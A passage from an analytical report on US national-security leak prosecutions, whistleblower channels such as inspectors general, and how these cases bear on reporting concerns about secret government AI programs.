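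Hale served much of his sentence in a communications management unit at the federal prison in Marion, Illinois. The Bureau of Prisons created these units mainly for prisoners with links to terrorism. Staff closely monitor and limit calls and letters, and they prohibit physical contact during visits. The placement, which the judge had not ordered, was a severe addition to the sentence for someone whose offence was talking to a journalist. Hale left custody in 2024.

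### Sentences in other leak cases

The table compares Hale with seven other people. It classifies a disclosure as revealing alleged abuse if it concerned misconduct by the US government, regardless of how a court viewed it.

| Person | What they disclosed | Alleged abuse? | Conviction | Sentence | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, army analyst | More than 250,000 diplomatic cables, military reports, and video of an airstrike that killed civilians | Yes, for part of the material | Espionage Act and military offences | 35 years (2013) | About 7 years; President Obama commuted the rest |
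| John Kiriakou, former CIA officer | The name of a covert CIA officer | Disputed; he had also spoken publicly about CIA waterboarding | Intelligence Identities Protection Act | 30 months (2013) | About 2 years |
| Terry Albury, FBI agent | FBI rules on recruiting informants and investigating minorities and journalists | Yes | Espionage Act | 4 years (2018) | About 2 years |
| Daniel Hale, contractor | Drone warfare documents | Yes | Espionage Act | 45 months (2021) | About 3 years |
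| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | A report on Russian attempts to hack US voting systems | No; it concerned a foreign government | Espionage Act | 63 months (2018) | About 4 years |
| Joshua Schulte, former CIA engineer | CIA hacking tools | No | Espionage Act, computer crimes, lying to the FBI, and child abuse images | 40 years (2024) | In custody since 2017 |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Intelligence on the war in Ukraine and other subjects, posted in an online chat group | No | Espionage Act | 15 years (2024) | In custody since April 2023 |
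| Asif Rahman, CIA analyst | Documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran | No | Espionage Act | 37 months (2025) | In custody since November 2024 |

Leakers who alleged abuse did not reliably get shorter sentences. Hale got 45 months, while Rahman got 37 for exposing an ally's war plans. The amount and sensitivity of the material and a guilty plea seem to matter more, but the cases are too few and too different to separate these influences. Schulte's 40-year sentence, for example, was partly for the child abuse images. Hale's sentence was the fourth-longest for such a leak at the time, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*.

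Other leak cases had very different outcomes. Prosecutors reduced the charges against Thomas Drake of the NSA to a misdemeanour. Jeffrey Sterling of the CIA was sentenced to 42 months in prison after a trial. Edward Snowden remains in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, shared classified information with his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine.

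### The government's case for prosecution

The case for prosecuting people like Hale is stronger than the drone documents he leaked might suggest. The president and the officials he authorises decide what to declassify, and voters can hold the president responsible. A leaker makes that decision alone, and nobody can reverse it. If each of the several million Americans with security clearances could lawfully publish whatever they thought harmless or important, the least cautious of them would decide what stayed secret.

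This argument is stronger when a program is compartmentalized, because an analyst who sees only one part may not know that a harmless-looking detail would help an adversary identify an informant or work out how an interception system operates.

Leaks can endanger the people they name. WikiLeaks published some of Manning's material without removing the names of people who had helped the United States, and the Justice Department said this put them at "grave and imminent risk". But at Manning's sentencing, the general who had led the military's review of the damage testified that he knew of no one killed because the leak had named them. The danger may still have been real, since officials spent months warning people and moving some of them.

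There is also a practical reason for ignoring motive. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet ship to *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. He said he wanted to alert the public to the Soviet threat and build support for a larger defence budget. Prosecutors said he wanted money and a job at the magazine. If motive were a defence, a jury would have to decide which account was true and perhaps whether a larger defence budget was a good cause.

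These arguments are strongest when others can put the leaked material to use. Criminals and foreign governments can reuse hacking tools like the ones Schulte leaked. They could also reuse code for sabotaging a rival's training runs, or the weights of a secret AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system). The arguments are much weaker for a table of how often strikes killed the wrong people.

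The public has no good way to tell how dangerous Hale's leak was. Prosecutors told the court that Islamic State had reprinted two of his documents in a guidebook for followers. Harry Cooper, a former senior CIA official who reviewed the documents for the defence, replied that they had posed no substantial risk when they came out. He argued, according to The Intercept, that an enemy who had gained a real advantage would never advertise it. His argument goes a little far, because a scattered organisation might well publish advice on avoiding drones. But The Dissenter's *Judge Reduces Burden On Prosecutors In Espionage Act Case Against Drone Whistleblower* reports that prosecutors said they did not intend to argue at sentencing that the leak had caused actual harm, and that the judge refused to make them produce any damage assessments. The evidence of potential harm stayed under seal.

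Uneven enforcement also weakens the government's position. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who supported a pardon for Morison, warned that prosecuting leakers evenhandedly "could imperil an entire administration", because senior officials leak so often. President Clinton granted the pardon in 2001.

### How investigators identify leakers

Investigators mostly find leakers through the agencies' own computer records. Each time Hale printed a document, the system recorded who printed it and when. ClearanceJobs (2019), a news site for people with security clearances, calls this "forensically low hanging fruit" because only a limited number of people will have printed any given document. The indictment listed the printing dates beside the publication dates. FCW's *DOJ charges former intel contractor with drone leaks* (2019) reports that investigators also examined his activity on a classified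 work computer and his searches on an unclassified one.

Hale sometimes used an encrypted messaging service, and he owned a thumb drive with Tails, an operating system designed to leave few traces. But his phone listed the reporter as a contact, and another thumb drive still held a page marked "SECRET" that he had tried to delete. Encryption can hide what a source tells a reporter, but it doesn't remove the printer's record of what the source printed.

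The government identified Winner in a few days. The Intercept had shown it a copy of the report to check that it was real, and a crease in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out. Six people had printed it, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. In Albury's case, the same outlet had filed public records requests that named specific internal FBI documents, and the bureau looked up who had opened those documents.

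Trying to hide the traces of a leak can add to the evidence against the leaker. Schulte deleted log files after copying the CIA's tools, and prosecutors used the deletions against him. Teixeira searched a classified system for the word "leak" as news of his own leak was breaking, and the system recorded the search.

When internal records don't identify a leaker, investigators can turn to the journalist's metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. While looking for the source of a story about a foiled al-Qaeda bomb plot, the Justice Department obtained the calling records of 20 Associated Press phone lines. News reports said the department could not identify the source, former FBI bomb technician Donald Sachtleben, without those records. He received a 43-month prison sentence for the leak.

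### Journalists' records and the 2026 search

The Associated Press case and the Justice Department's seizure of a Fox News reporter's emails in the Kim investigation caused an outcry in 2013. That year the department promised to notify journalists and negotiate with them before taking their records, except in unusual cases. In July 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland barred prosecutors from using subpoenas or warrants against journalists for their newsgathering, with narrow exceptions. The department wrote the ban into its regulations in October 2022.

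But a regulation is much easier to undo than a statute. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Garland's protections, citing leaks that undermined President Trump's policies, and new rules followed in May. Prosecutors can again seek journalists' testimony, notes and phone records to find a source, although the rules still require high-level approval and, generally, advance notice. Congress considered the PRESS Act, which would have put strong limits into law, but did not pass it. The federal appeals court for Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon have their headquarters, held in the Sterling case that journalists have no privilege against testifying about their sources.

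On 14 January 2026, federal agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covered the federal workforce. They took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a portable hard drive and a smart watch, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Judge bars government from 'wholesale' search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices*. They were looking for evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor whom a grand jury indicted that month for unlawfully keeping and transmitting classified defence information.

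The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally forbids searches for a journalist's work materials unless there is probable cause to believe that the journalist has committed a related crime. The department's warrant application did not mention the act, which troubled the magistrate judge, William Porter, according to FindLaw. The omission matters because a magistrate usually hears only from the government before approving a search. The act protects journalists less in leak cases, because receiving defence secrets can count as the related crime.

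In February Porter barred the government from searching the devices itself. He held that seizing all of a reporter's electronic work, including the tools she needed to keep reporting, restrained her First Amendment rights. He ordered a court-supervised review limited to information relevant to the Perez-Lugones case. He also doubted that a separate team of government lawyers should screen the files first, because many of Natanson's confidential sources might be federal employees. Weeks before the search, Natanson had written that more than a thousand people had contacted her about their work in government, almost none of whom had any connection to Perez-Lugones.

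## Two complaints made through official channels: Thomas Drake and the 2025 complaint against the intelligence chief

Officials often argue that people like Daniel Hale should have used official channels. Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the NSA, used them for years before he spoke to a reporter. An intelligence employee, still anonymous, used them in 2025 to complain about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Drake reported a failing computer system, and the 2025 complaint was about the handling of a single intelligence report. Neither case involved AI, but an employee who wanted to report a secret AI program would use much the same channels.

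### Drake and the Trailblazer program

In the late 1990s the NSA was struggling to keep up with email and mobile phones. A small team under William Binney, one of the agency's leading mathematicians, built a cheap system called ThinThread to sort intercepted messages. It encrypted Americans' identities until analysts had legal grounds to see them. The agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors would build, and Binney retired in October 2001 with two colleagues, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis.

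The NSA hired Drake that same year to help it catch up with the new technology (D'Isidoro, 2014, *Protecting Whistleblowers and Secrets in the Intelligence Community*). Drake came to believe that Trailblazer did not work, wasted enormous sums and did too little to protect Americans' privacy. He reported this to his supervisors, the NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees.

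In September 2002 Binney, Wiebe and Loomis filed a formal complaint with the Pentagon's inspector general, together with Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House intelligence committee. All four had left their government jobs. Drake still had his, so he kept his name off the complaint, but he became one of the auditors' main witnesses and gave them documents.

The auditors finished in December 2004, 27 months later. They largely agreed with the complaint, finding that the NSA was using its money inefficiently and might end up with a less capable system that took longer to build and cost significantly more. They also found that staff feared punishment for talking to them. The audit was classified, and the public saw none of it until a heavily redacted version came out in 2011.

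The NSA carried on with Trailblazer. Drake, who had seen no results, began talking to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, which ran a series on the agency's problems starting in January 2006. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer that year, after spending $1.2 billion on it. The articles probably helped end it, although the program was in such trouble by then that it might have ended soon anyway.

### The raids and the prosecution

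The FBI came across Drake while looking for someone else. It wanted to find the sources for a December 2005 *New York Times* story revealing that the NSA was wiretapping Americans without warrants. On 26 July 2007 armed agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, the four people who had signed the complaint. Binney says an agent pointed a gun at him as he came out of the shower. Agents searched Drake's home that November. Prosecutors never charged the other four.

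John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped the Justice Department identify Drake. If so, the office exposed a witness it was supposed to protect. Whether or not the allegation is true, signing the complaint had placed four people among the few known to be unhappy with the NSA.

On 14 April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts: five under the Espionage Act for keeping defence information, one for obstructing justice and four for lying to investigators. He faced up to 35 years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving secrets to the reporter, and he has always said he gave her nothing classified.

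The case rested on five documents. The NSA had marked one unclassified and posted it on its internal network, and it declassified another a few months after the indictment. Drake's lawyers said that he had kept some of the papers because of his work with the inspector general. William Leonard, who had once run the government office that oversees classification, agreed to testify for the defence.

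In June 2011, days before Drake's trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts rather than disclose material that Judge Richard Bennett thought the defence needed. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of an agency computer. Bennett sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. He refused to add the $50,000 fine that prosecutors wanted, and criticised them for taking so long to bring charges and then dropping the case.

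By then, Drake had lost his security clearance and most of his pension. The government had also forced him out of a post at the National Defense University in 2008, and he ended up working in an Apple store.

The bans on reprisals came too late for Drake. They might have helped him keep his job and clearance, but would not have stopped the FBI from searching his house or prosecutors from charging him.

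Trailblazer is also a fairly good guide to how an inspector general might handle a complaint that a secret AI system does not work. The auditors judged a complicated technical program and got it broadly right, but they needed more than two years. An agency could replace an AI model several times in that period, and an accurate audit of a retired model would be of limited use.

### The complaint against Gabbard

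The 2025 complaint concerned an NSA intercept of a call between two foreign nationals discussing someone close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. An intelligence official told CBS that analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said Gabbard took a paper copy to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. He said Gabbard then told the NSA to send the details only to her, instead of distributing them in a normal report.

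The employee alleged that somebody had restricted the report "for political purposes", and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, also for political reasons, to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime. Most of the dates below come from Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter by the employee's lawyers. Others come from the inspector general's letter to Congress, which CNN described in Bertrand (2026), *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*.

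- **Mid-April 2025:** The employee sends a one-page complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general, leaving out anything from a compartment.
- **9 May:** Gabbard places Dennis Kirk, one of her advisers, in the inspector general's office. He continues to report to her.
- **21 May:** The employee completes the complaint by adding classified evidence.
- **4 June:** Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decides that the allegations would be an urgent concern if they were true, but cannot tell whether they are credible.
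- **6 June:** Johnson's office informs the employee, who asks the same day for guidance on contacting the intelligence committees securely.
- **9 June:** After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible. She still can't assess the second. The employee does not learn of this finding until the following February.
- **June onwards:** The inspector general's office asks Gabbard's lawyers for the guidance at least once a month.
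- **October:** The Senate confirms Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, as inspector general.
- **21 November:** The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard to ask for the guidance.
- **Early December:** Fox raises the matter with Gabbard, who says she had not known about it and promises to act.
- **30 January 2026:** Gabbard approves sending the complaint to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*.
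- **2 February:** *The Wall Street Journal* reveals that the complaint exists, and Fox makes it available to the Gang of Eight.

Lawmakers therefore waited 257 days after the complaint was completed to see it. Some of them or their staff read it on 2 February, and Fox's office arranged to show it to the rest over the next two days, according to the Associated Press (2026). They could not take notes and had to hand it back.

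The complaint they read was heavily redacted. The Republican chairs of the two intelligence committees, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, dismissed it as not credible. Cotton called it an attempt by the president's critics to undermine policies they disliked. Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, judged that the chairs' response made the complaint unlikely to go further. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said he could not judge whether the complaint was true because of the redactions.

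Cotton and Crawford had some support from the fact that Johnson, a career official with no obvious reason to protect Gabbard, had rejected the main allegation. But nobody outside the government knows what evidence changed Johnson's mind, and she never reached a view on the alleged failure to report a crime.

Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, which lets a president keep some internal advice from Congress. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected in a letter on 24 February (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). They called the claim unprecedented for a report of this kind and asked whether the president had made it himself. Press reports had identified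 the person discussed in the call as Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this but pointed out that Kushner was not a senior official.

The privilege claim looks weak for the intercept, because it is hard to see how the privilege could cover a phone call between two foreigners. The government might reasonably argue that Gabbard's conversations with Wiles were privileged.

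### Gabbard's explanation

Gabbard denied any wrongdoing. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that everything she did was within her legal authority (*Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*). Warner had accused her of missing a 21-day deadline for sending the complaint to Congress. She replied in a post on X that the deadline applies only when an inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and credible, and that this had not happened (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*).

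She was right about that, because Johnson had never found the complaint credible. The better criticism concerns the security guidance, which the employee needed before going to the committees. Gabbard's general counsel argued that the law set no deadline for providing it, and Whistleblower Aid conceded that he might be "technically correct".

Her office and Fox attributed the delay to the complaint's unusual sensitivity, a 43-day government shutdown, and the Senate's slowness in confirming officials. Gabbard also said that her acting general counsel had never told her the guidance was outstanding. The shutdown began in October, so it can't explain the four months before that. Fox wrote that the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, and that the agency behind it would normally brief it only to the Gang of Eight, and only orally. But his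 office had arranged for a complaint to be carried to Congress by hand once before, in 2020.

Gabbard blamed the employee for putting highly classified details in the complaint when a reference to them would have been enough. The employee's lawyers say that the original page contained no such details and that investigators asked for the rest. Gabbard also said she first saw the complaint in late January. This is consistent with Fox's account, since he could have discussed the complaint with her in December without showing it to her. But his account means that she knew about the problem for almost two months before approving the complaint's release.

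Gabbard's lawyers may have neglected the request, or somebody may have deliberately suppressed it. An outsider can't tell which, and the law offered the employee no remedy in either case.

The employee had still not received guidance on meeting the committees when Warner and Himes wrote their letter. Two weeks earlier, Gabbard's general counsel had warned Bakaj that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material while briefing Congress, according to Newsday. Whistleblower Aid gave the office until 13 February to provide the guidance and threatened to sue. There is no public sign that the employee met either committee. They could have met in secret, but the chairs had already reached their conclusions by then.

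Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, saying her husband had a rare bone cancer, according to the Associated Press' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director* (2026). Nothing connects her departure to the complaint. The duty to provide guidance belongs to the office, so it passed to her successors.

### Why the 2019 complaint reached Congress

An earlier complaint met similar resistance but reached Congress much faster. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed an urgent concern alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible on 26 August and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, who should have forwarded it within a week.

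Maguire's office consulted the Justice Department and held the complaint back. In its *Sept 13 Letter* (2019), the office argued that the law on urgent concerns did not apply because the complaint concerned someone outside the intelligence community. The Justice Department agreed in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), arguing that a president's phone call with a foreign leader was not an "intelligence activity" under the director's authority.

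On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the House intelligence committee that he had received a complaint, found it urgent and credible, and sent it to Maguire, but he did not reveal its contents (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). Four days later the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, announced a subpoena (Just Security, *Q&A on Whistleblower Complaint Being Withheld from Congressional Intelligence Committees*, 2019). Newspapers soon learned what the complaint was about. The White House gave way on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed the complaint, and the House impeached the president that December.

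Congress responded by giving inspectors general the final say on what counts as an urgent concern, and the change helped somewhat in the Gabbard case. Fox wrote that he would probably not have called the complaint urgent, but he accepted Johnson's decision and sent it on. The later complaint was held up at a different step, the security guidance, which Congress had not fixed.

Politics probably mattered more than the wording of the law. In 2019 the opposition party controlled the House, so Schiff could issue a subpoena. In 2025 the president's party chaired both intelligence committees. Warner said the Gang of Eight had negotiated with Gabbard for six months to see the complaint, so some lawmakers knew about it by the summer but still could not get it.

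The subject of each complaint also mattered. Most of the 2019 complaint described a conversation that the White House could publish without exposing a source, whereas the 2025 complaint depended on an intercept. The press helped in both cases, though it is hard to say how much. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, credits front-page stories with forcing the release of the 2025 complaint, but Gabbard approved the release three days before the *Journal* published. She may have known that a story was coming, or her office may already have given in to pressure from the lawyers and lawmakers.

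The 2019 complaint succeeded, but the people behind it suffered for it. WCBM, drawing on CNN, reported that Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. In April 2026, Gabbard's office asked the Justice Department to investigate former intelligence employees over their part in the impeachment. The Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026) identified Atkinson and the complainant as the targets.

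ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* said that the whistleblower had no first-hand knowledge of the call, that Atkinson had relied on two biased witnesses, and that he had ignored a supervisor's worry that the complaint was rushed. McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three senior House Republicans, had already objected to the second-hand information within days of the complaint's release. Second-hand information is a fair reason to check a complaint carefully, but a poor reason to prosecute the person who made it, especially as the White House's own record of the call supported the central claim. *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) called the referral retaliation.

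A referral is only a request for prosecutors to look at a case, but it shows employees that a complaint made through the proper channel and upheld by an inspector general could put them under criminal investigation several years later.

### Dismissing the inspectors general

The official route also depends on inspectors general being able to anger the people they investigate without losing their jobs. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. They included Robert Storch at the defence department, whose predecessors had handled the Trailblazer complaint. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither.

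Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could send Congress the required notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

Johnson was not among those dismissed, but she was only acting in her post and could easily be replaced. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* (2026), Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, praised her independence. He called it "deeply problematic" to place people with evident political loyalties in an inspector general's office, and had both Kirk and Fox in mind. Gabbard's press secretary had defended Kirk's appointment by saying that he found evidence of politicisation among the existing staff. No public evidence shows that Kirk influenced the complaint.

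Fox seems willing to challenge the agencies. In his *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), submitted to the House intelligence committee in June, he accused them of "delay, deter, deny" tactics and asked for his own criminal investigators. He said that his office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years and that a review had found systemic delays in handling them.

He also described a complaint from January 2026 about how one agency had investigated members of the director's staff. Fox's office asked that agency's inspector general's office whether it was looking into the same matter. The agency's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had opened a review eight days earlier. When the 14 days for a decision ran out, Fox was not confident that he had the evidence he needed.

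However, he mostly criticized the agencies, not the director who had once employed him. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, none of which went to Congress. Fox ruled that three were not urgent. Two complainants were ineligible, one withdrew, and one case was still open. At least some of these decisions look sensible, since one complaint was about an individual employment dispute. In the same six months, the office completed six investigations into alleged reprisals, four of which had case numbers from 2023. It partly upheld one and rejected the other five.

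### If the director's office ran the AI program

The director of national intelligence now leads the administration's AI task force and controls the guidance that some complainants need. If the director's office told Congress that an AI system was safe when the office's own tests suggested otherwise, an employee there who found out could complain to Fox. An employee of the office would not be unusual in complaining to him, since its staff made 111 of the 318 complaints to his hotline in the six months to March 2026, compared with 17 from the NSA.

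Fox would then have to find out whether the complaint was credible. The law gives him direct access to information in any compartment, but he told Congress in the semiannual report that his office lacks the technical means to reach most records held by agencies outside the director's office. His office often has to ask components "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the inquiry. An AI system would make this dependence worse, because the people able to retrieve and explain the right logs would usually be those who had built it. Two weeks would rarely be enough to test a model properly. Fox seems to have anticipated some of this, since he asked the House committee for explicit power to inspect every system, with no exception for "novel technologies".

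Fox recently turned away an employee of a defence contractor who alleged fraud, because the employer did not count as part of the intelligence community. He referred the case to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer at an AI company that supplied only the military might get the same answer. In another recent case, Fox rejected a complaint partly because the employee had no first-hand knowledge of what officials intended. Most people in a secret AI program would have the same difficulty because the work is compartmented. Fox later received evidence in that second case that had not been available during the 14 days.

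If Fox could not decide in time, the employee would need guidance from the director whose program was the subject of the complaint. The deadline in the Senate's bill would help. Under it, the 2025 complainant would have had an answer by 13 June 2025, almost eight months before anyone in Congress read the complaint. But the director could still meet the deadline with guidance that allowed only a redacted document and a short meeting with the Gang of Eight, and the courts would probably not intervene.

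The employee could make a complaint harder to stop by putting the most secret details in a separate appendix, as the 2019 complainant did. A sentence such as "The system failed its safety test, and the committees were told that it passed" reveals little about how the system works. The employee could also tell the committees at once that the complaint exists, so that lawmakers can ask for it. This works much better when at least one committee chairman wants to ask.

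Choosing a different inspector general would also help. Many AI programs will use another agency's data or computers. If that agency is the NSA, an employee there could complain to the NSA's inspector general, whose reports reach Congress through the defence secretary. This would bypass the director of national intelligence, but it would help only if the defence secretary was not involved in the program too. Someone working on a system built entirely within the director's office would not have that choice.

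## Leaks about sabotage programs: Jeffrey Sterling and the operations against Iran

In March 2003 Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, complained to Congress about an operation to sabotage Iran's nuclear weapons work. Details of the operation later appeared in a book, and a jury convicted him of leaking them, which he denies doing. Someone who thought an American plan to sabotage a rival's AI would backfire might have a similar complaint and face similar choices.

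### The Merlin operation

The CIA's agent was a Russian engineer living in the United States, known at the trial as Merlin. The agency wanted him to give Iran the plans for a fire set, the device that triggers the explosives in a nuclear weapon, while posing as a scientist with secrets to sell. An American nuclear laboratory had put hidden flaws in the plans. In cables quoted in emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015), CIA officers wrote that they hoped to send Iran's scientists "down blind alleys" and waste their time and money. The agency spent at least $1.5 million on the plans.

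In early 2000 Merlin wrapped the plans in newspaper and left them in a mailbox at Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Iran never replied. The CIA nevertheless counted the delivery as a success, and within weeks it was discussing a similar approach to another country, probably Iraq.

Sterling was Merlin's case officer from November 1998 to May 2000. He worried that Iranian engineers would find and correct the flaws and keep the rest of a good design. The flaws had delayed an American laboratory team by only three months, according to emptywheel's *Walter Pincus' Great Intelligence Work* (2015), though Iran's engineers might have needed much longer. In his book *State of War*, the *New York Times* reporter James Risen wrote that Merlin spotted a flaw almost immediately and told the Iranians about it in a letter, and that Iran already had black-market plans to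 compare with the CIA's.

Parts of this account are disputed. Walter Pincus of *The Washington Post* argued that the CIA had helped to write the letter and had always meant the letter to mention some errors. Marcy Wheeler, who writes emptywheel and attended most of the trial, replied that the CIA had told Merlin only that the plans were incomplete, and that it had no copy of what he left in Vienna. A CIA spokeswoman said every chapter of the book contained "serious inaccuracies", SpaceWar reported. Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser at the time of the leak, testified that the operation was one of the few ways the United States had to disrupt Iran's program, according to KSL's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. No public evidence shows whether Iran used the plans, so the operation may have slowed Iran's program, helped it or had no effect.

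### The complaint to the Senate

Sterling had other quarrels with the CIA by the time he complained. In 2000 he alleged that it had denied him assignments because he was African American. He later sued, but the courts dismissed the case because he could not pursue it without revealing state secrets. The CIA fired him in January 2002. He then fought its reviewers over what he could publish in his memoirs, and sued again on 4 March 2003.

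The next day Sterling met two staff members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and told them about Merlin. This was legal. Even the indictment, *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (2010), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, accepted that the meeting was consistent with his secrecy agreements. But it also accused him of misleading the staff by basing his case on a single remark that he had misrepresented. Prosecutors did not charge him for what he told the Senate, but an employee who read the indictment might still hesitate to take a technical concern to Congress.

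The two staff members were sceptical, partly because of Sterling's disputes with the CIA, and one was annoyed that he had not gone to the agency's inspector general first. The committee did little for seven weeks. One of the staff members wrote a report on 25 April, after the FBI had opened a leak investigation. It recorded a plan to ask the CIA how it made sure that altered designs did not help their recipients. That was the right question, but there is no public sign of an answer.

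Sterling had already spoken to Risen, who had written about his discrimination case a year earlier, before he met the Senate committee. Phone records show a call from his home to Risen's on 27 February, six days before that meeting, and six more in March. On 3 April Risen told the CIA that he knew about the operation. Rice and George Tenet, the CIA director, met Risen and his editor and argued that a story would damage national security and endanger Merlin. The *Times* agreed not to publish, and Risen instead put the material in his book, which came out in January 2006.

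### The fight over Risen's testimony

The FBI's lead agent, Ashley Hunt, at first thought the most likely source was someone on the Senate committee's staff. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, refused to cooperate, and according to emptywheel this meant the FBI could never fully rule out the staff. Hunt turned to Sterling after the CIA told her about a February 2003 call from a lawyer, Mark Zaid. She testified that Zaid had warned the agency that a former client was worried about a nuclear operation and was threatening to go to the press, and that he later confirmed the client was Sterling. Sterling's earlier objections helped make him a suspect, as happened with the NSA employees who complained about Trailblazer.

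A grand jury indicted Sterling in December 2010 on ten counts, seven of them under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors wanted Risen to name his source and subpoenaed him three times, for the grand jury in 2008 and 2010 and for the trial in 2011. Judge Leonie Brinkema largely sided with Risen, but in July 2013 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit overruled her by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (2013). The majority held that a reporter who witnesses a crime, which in a leak case is the conversation with the source, must testify like anyone else unless the government is acting in bad faith.

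Judge Roger Gregory dissented, arguing that courts should weigh the news value of a leak against the harm it caused. He thought the government had not clearly explained the harm in this case. He considered a reporter's claim strongest when the leak raised moral, legal or strategic questions about government policy, and very weak when the leak revealed a weapon design or an imminent attack. A leak about AI sabotage could easily raise such policy questions and also reveal a weapon design or an imminent attack.

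In 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear Risen's appeal, leaving in place a ruling that allowed prosecutors to question him. Prosecutors indicated that he would not be punished for refusing to name his sources, and they did not call him to testify. The ruling still stands, so a future source has to rely on a reporter's willingness to go to jail or on the government's reluctance to jail reporters.

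### Conviction on circumstantial evidence

At the trial in January 2015, prosecutors had no message in which Sterling gave Risen a secret. Hunt had found records of 47 phone calls between the two men, but she conceded that none of the information in their emails was classified and that she could not tell what some of the messages meant, according to Courthouse News' *In CIA Leak Trial, Feds See Smoking Gun in Call Records*. The longest of the early 2003 calls lasted 91 seconds.

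The rest of the case came from the book and from Sterling's behaviour. Much of the chapter follows Merlin's case officer and presents him very favourably. Prosecutors said it also described two secret meetings, and that only Sterling had attended both. In March 2003, Sterling emailed Risen a news story about Iran's nuclear program with the comment "All the more reason to wonder". The email disappeared from Sterling's account between April and July 2006, around the time he received a subpoena.

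Sterling's lawyers suggested other possible sources, including Merlin and the Senate staff, all of whom denied it. *Leak Prosecutors Criticize Sterling Subpoena to Senate* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that prosecutors called the lawyers' 2011 request to subpoena the Senate "frivolous". More than 90 people had known about the operation. Wheeler also points out that Risen knew things that Sterling apparently did not, such as the approaches to other countries. The jury could reasonably conclude that Sterling had talked to Risen about Merlin, but Sterling was probably not Risen's only source.

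On 26 January, after three days of deliberation, the jury convicted Sterling on all nine remaining counts. Sentencing guidelines suggested 235 months, or more than 19 years. Judge Brinkema said that was too high, according to Courthouse News, and gave him 42 months. UPI (2015) reported that she also wanted to send a message to others at the CIA. The Intercept (2015) noted that the sentence was harsher than those of Petraeus, Kiriakou and Kim.

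In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 42 Months in Prison for Leaking*, the US attorney said that Sterling had leaked for "his own vindictive purposes". He may well have been angry. He could still have been right about whether engineers could repair the blueprint, but his anger gave both the Senate staff and the CIA an easy reason to discount him.

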